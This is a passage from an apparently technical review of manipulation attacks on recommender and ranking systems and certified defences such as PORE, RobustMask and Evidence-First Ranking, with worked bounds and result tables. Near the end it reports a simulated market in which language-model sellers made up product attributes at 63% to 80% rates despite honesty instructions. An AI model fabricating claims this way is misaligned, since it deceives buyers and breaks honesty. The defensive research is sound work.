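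Telling sellers why a listing was flagged could make such an attack easier. A seller who learns that a listing scored 0.8 for comparative claims only needs to soften the comparison until it scores 0.7. Bagga and colleagues showed how well this kind of feedback can work by optimising rewriting prompts to avoid flags. A platform could limit how often a seller may revise a flagged listing, but a seller with several accounts could get around the limit.

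## Can a platform guarantee a limit on what an edit can gain?

Tests of trained defences and detectors only show how well they cope with the attacks researchers tried. A certificate proves that no manipulation of a stated kind, even one nobody has thought of, can change the result by more than a stated amount. A platform can get such a guarantee for the covers and titles of new videos with modest drawbacks. Guarantees are harder to get for product listings, because sellers write nearly everything in them.

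The earlier limit on a dot-product score is a kind of certificate, but it depends on how far an edit moves z, which nobody knows in advance. A useful certificate must either limit the edits or ensure that no edit moves z far.

### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people read too much into certificates. A certificate covers only the changes it specifies, so a limit for small changes to pixel values usually doesn't apply to a rotated photo. It also doesn't show whether the original input was honest. If a seller first uploads an item with a title tuned to raise its rank, a certificate for that title protects the inflated rank as well as it would an honest one.

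A certificate doesn't show that the results are good. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a perfect certificate but is useless, and a recommender that ignores titles has a perfect certificate against edited titles. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification on the ground that it ends the cycle in which attackers break each new defence. For item content, a guarantee seems worth having if it covers the changes sellers actually make and the recommendations stay good.

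### Guarantees about histories and fake users

The first certificates for recommenders dealt with interaction data. Liu, Xia and colleagues studied factorisation machines in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines* (2020). The model's inputs are yes/no features, such as the user's identity, the item's brand and each item in the user's history. It adds up a weight for every feature present and a dot product for every pair of those features. The certificate establishes whether adding up to q items to a user's history could flip the model's prediction of whether the user will choose the item.

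Each added item's individual effect is easy to calculate, so the method takes the q largest effects. Calculating the added items' effects on one another exactly would require trying every combination, so the method instead takes the largest q(q+1)/2 entries from the table of pairwise products, even if they don't all belong to the same q items.

Suppose q is 2 and there are three candidates, A, B and C. Their products with themselves are 4, 4 and 1, and their products with each other are −3 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The best real choice is B and C, which adds 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The shortcut adds the three largest entries, which gives a limit of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The three largest entries always add up to at least as much as the entries for any real choice, so the limit can be too high but never too low. If the prediction stays the same at the limit, no attack of that size can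 change it.

On Frappe, a dataset of app use, adding two random items changed 1.4% of predictions, while adding the two most harmful items found by a search changed 35.4%. Training against the calculated limit raised the average number of additions guaranteed not to change a prediction from 1.6 to 5.3 on Frappe and from 1.8 to 7.4 on Amazon data. Accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point on each dataset.

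Tags and categories are also yes/no features, so the method could probably extend to them. But Liu and colleagues changed only the user's history, because changing other fields can alter what the example means. Their certificate therefore covers false clicks but not edited metadata.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers fake accounts. The method trains up to 100,000 recommenders, each on a random group of users, and gives each user the items that these recommenders suggest most often. If there are few fake accounts, many of the groups contain none, so the fake accounts can't affect the recommenders trained on those groups. The method guarantees that at least r of a user's N recommended items stay the same whatever ratings e fake accounts give.

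On the smallest dataset, with 943 users and groups of 200, one fake account would be missing from 79% of the groups. With ten fake accounts, only 9% of the groups would contain none of them, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Smaller groups make the guarantee hold against more fake accounts, but the recommenders trained on them are less accurate. Without an attack, the vote recommended about as well as a single recommender trained on all users, so the main drawback is the extra computing.

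PORE's guarantee does little against promotion. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations are safe, the tenth is still open, which is enough for a promoted item. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many users a promoted item can reach. PORE's vote wouldn't help against edited content either, because an edited title is the same in every group and would affect every recommender that used titles.

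### Guarantees about words

Research on search engines is closer to the problem of edited item content. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, call a ranking certified if synonym swaps cannot move any document from outside the top K into the top K. They average each document's score over many copies with randomly substituted words, which makes the effect of any particular swap easier to bound. The guarantee depends on knowing which synonyms the attacker may use.

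*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a vote on which of two documents is more relevant. When an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies hide enough of them for the attack to fail. RobustMask certified over 20% of top-ten candidates against any change to up to 30% of a document's words, and ranking quality fell by 1% to 2%.

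That would barely cover the mildest attacks on titles. TextFooler's synonym swaps changed roughly 30% of a typical title, and TextSimu rewrites the whole text. A seller can also change the photo. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a joint certificate for changes to text and images in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, but they tested it on safety filters, not recommenders.

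### Scoring a new video from its footage

A limit that holds for any edit needs a different approach. When Wang and colleagues compared defences against REAP, their attack on video packaging, a model given only the footage ranked cold videos better than one that also had the packaging (Recall@100 of 0.170 against 0.113). However, it ranked warm videos worse (NDCG@10 of 0.021 against 0.0475).

Their defence, Evidence-First Ranking, uses the footage for cold videos and leaves warm videos to the existing recommender. It scores a cold video like this:

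1. Take 16 frames spread evenly over the video. A text detector finds any writing in them and covers it with a blurred background, so a caption in the footage can't influence the score.
2. Encode the frames and average the results, weighting each frame by its share of the running time.
3. Turn the average into a body embedding, ẑ, with a small network trained on warm videos, and rescale it to length one.
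4. Turn the cover, the title with its hashtags and the text on the cover into a second vector, r, whose length is at most one. A gate, σ, between 0 and 1 shrinks this vector if the packaging matches nothing in the footage.
5. Add the two:

**z = ẑ + γ × σ × r**

The platform chooses γ, the most that packaging may count. At γ = 0, only the footage matters.

### Why no cover or title can move the score far

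The user vector, h, also has length one. The score is the dot product of h and z:

**score = h · ẑ + γ × σ × (h · r)**

The cover and title don't affect the first part. In the second part, h · r lies between −1 and 1, because the absolute value of a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, and neither vector is longer than 1. The gate is at most 1, so the second part lies between −γ and γ. The score therefore stays within γ of the body-only score, whatever the cover and title.

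Suppose γ is 0.02 and the footage alone gives a score of 0.30. Any packaging then produces a score between 0.28 and 0.32. An edit can therefore change the score by up to 2γ, or 0.04, if it replaces the worst possible packaging for that user with the best. Wang and colleagues write at one point that no packaging edit can move a score by more than γ, but this is true only when the change is measured from the footage-only score. Their certificate is still valid, because it compares the video's actual rank before the edit with its rank at the highest possible score, h · ẑ + γ.

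Unlike the earlier limit, this one does not depend on how far an edit moves the encoder's output z, because the system caps the length of r after encoding. In an ordinary recommender that rescales embeddings to length one, the same user's score could change by as much as 2, fifty times the limit here. The proof doesn't rely on the gate either, so the limit would hold even if a creator fooled the gate completely and σ were 1.

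### Putting new and established videos in one list

Different models score cold and warm videos, and their scores aren't on the same scale, so Evidence-First Ranking merges ranks instead. For each user, both models rank the whole catalogue. Each warm video takes its percentile from the warm model's ranking, and each cold video takes its percentile from the cold model's. The system then sorts the final list by percentile, so a cold video in the top 1% of its ranking appears beside warm videos in the top 1% of theirs.

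This keeps the warm videos in their original order. It also turns the limit on a cold video's score into a limit on its place in the final list, because a higher score never gives the video a worse place. When Wang and colleagues merged standardised scores instead, cold videos filled 46% of the top ten and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

### How tight the limit is, and what it costs

The table shows results on MicroLens with the SigLIP encoder. Gains are in percentage points of the catalogue, and the certified limit is the most any packaging edit could gain on average.

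| Setting | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, cold videos | Gain from REAP | Certified limit | Reach before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | None | 1.6% → 12.8% |
| γ = 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 3.3% → 5.0% |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 2.9% → 6.1% |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 3.0% → 9.2% |
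| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 2.4% → 9.6% |

At γ = 0.02, REAP gained 5.4 points, or about 1,070 places in a catalogue of 19,738, compared with 5,760 places without a defence. Recall on cold videos rose by half, and NDCG@10 fell by a little under 4%. The trained defences had either left more than half of the gain in place or reduced quality much more.

The guarantee quickly becomes useless as γ grows. At γ = 0.1, the certified limit of 27.7 points is almost as high as the gain REAP achieved with no defence. Wang and colleagues had fixed γ = 0.1 before seeing any results, and at that setting REAP gained slightly more than it did against strategic training. Their headline figures use γ = 0.02, which they chose after seeing the results. The proof holds for any γ, so this choice doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the reported quality at the best setting may be slightly too high.

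It's also doubtful whether packaging should count at all. Raising γ from 0 to 0.02 increased recall on cold videos only from 0.1637 to 0.1699 and slightly lowered NDCG@10. It also restored creators' ability to gain 5.4 points by manipulation. Packaging can contain information that the frames don't show, such as the language, but a platform worried about manipulation could reasonably ignore it for new videos.

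The certified limit was 1.4 to 1.7 times the gain of the strongest attack found. Some gap is inevitable, because the limit assumes the worst possible cover for each user separately, while a creator can publish only one cover for everyone. The version of strategic training that capped the influence of packaging had a looser provable limit of 46 to 50 points, although REAP gained only 13 to 15 against it.

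The results depend partly on the set-up. With the CLIP encoder, the gain fell from 33.8 to 6.7 points, but NDCG@10 fell by 6%. When warm videos also had ID vectors, strategic training did about as well against REAP as Evidence-First Ranking and lowered quality less. Evidence-First Ranking left a gain of 5.4 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 4.5%. But strategic training had no guarantee and ranked cold videos worse.

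On a second dataset of 8,779 short videos, the attack's gain fell from 31.6 to 5.0 points, but ranking cold videos by footage alone was no better than using the undefended model (Recall@100 of 0.0346 against 0.0352). With CLIP, it was worse (0.0252 against 0.0294). The guarantee holds on any data, but the defense doesn't always improve recommendations. Wang and colleagues expect footage to be a poor basis for ranking videos such as static slideshows.

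### When the creator changes the footage

The guarantee assumes that the footage stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when it changes by keeping REAP's best packaging and replacing part of each video with footage from a video popular with the target audience. Replacing 5% of the running time gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. These figures seem to be for scoring from footage alone, since packaging by itself already gains 5.4 points at γ = 0.02. The full system's results were close to these.

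Weighting frames by running time limits the influence of a brief insert. However, a video that is half gaming footage does contain gaming footage, and a good recommender should take that into account. Creators can copy footage without filming anything, so changing the body of a video may be easier than it first appears. Catching copies requires a separate system that recognises where footage came from.

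Creators could also get around the limit with text that the detector misses, because the system would treat it as footage. The system has no access to sound, and adding speech would give creators another input that is easy to change. The guarantee ends when a video stops being cold, because the ordinary recommender then takes over and uses the packaging again. A creator could change the cover after the first clicks, a tactic the study didn't test. Liu and Larson suggested freezing an image once its item begins to collect interactions, which would partly prevent this.

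### Does a product have a body?

The proof would also apply to a shop, since it requires only that the seller can't easily change one part of the score and that the rest is capped. For established products, the first part could be the record of clicks and purchases, although fake accounts can influence it.

Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CONCORD-Rec*, built a similar cap into a recommender that predicts semantic IDs. Content can raise or lower a code's score by at most a fixed amount, and if all content is missing, the prediction comes from behaviour alone. They designed it for missing or mismatched content, such as a soundtrack unrelated to the picture, and chose the cap for recommendation quality. The cap applies only to the content of items already in the user's history, so a seller who rewrites a listing so that the item gets different codes would avoid it.

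New products have no such record, and the seller supplies the photo as well as the text. Treating the photo as the body would protect against a rewritten title, but not against Liu and Larson's semantic attack, which pasted jeans into the photo. Capping both photo and text at a small γ would leave little to rank new products by, and would lose much of the gain that photos brought for cold items in He and McAuley's tests. Customers' photos and reviews come from people other than the seller, but they arrive only after the first sales, and some are fake. Price is hard to fake, but is probably a weak guide to taste.

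Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, start from the same difficulty. The platform relies on sellers for a product's attributes, so it can't check claims against the truth and learns of false ones only through complaints, some of them mistaken. In their simulated market, language models wrote the listings. Even with an instruction to be honest, they made up attributes at rates of 63% to 80% when competing for sales. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, by this amount each round:

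**penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(complaint rate − τ, 0)**

Here τ is the complaint rate that even honest sellers get, c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it heavier for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers check those sellers' claims less. With the study's values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller with a 7% complaint rate loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses 0.39c and one with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.17c.

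In the simulation, this closed most of the gap in consumer welfare between a market without punishment and one where the platform knows the truth. But that result also required sending the selling models a note to reconsider their actions whenever their reputation fell. A real platform could send a seller a similar message, but it can't make the seller's software reconsider.

A penalty of this kind discourages false claims but doesn't limit what any one edit can gain. It takes effect only after buyers complain, so a new listing can profit in the meantime. It would also never apply to accurate wording that a recommender happens to overrate, because buyers would have nothing to complain about.
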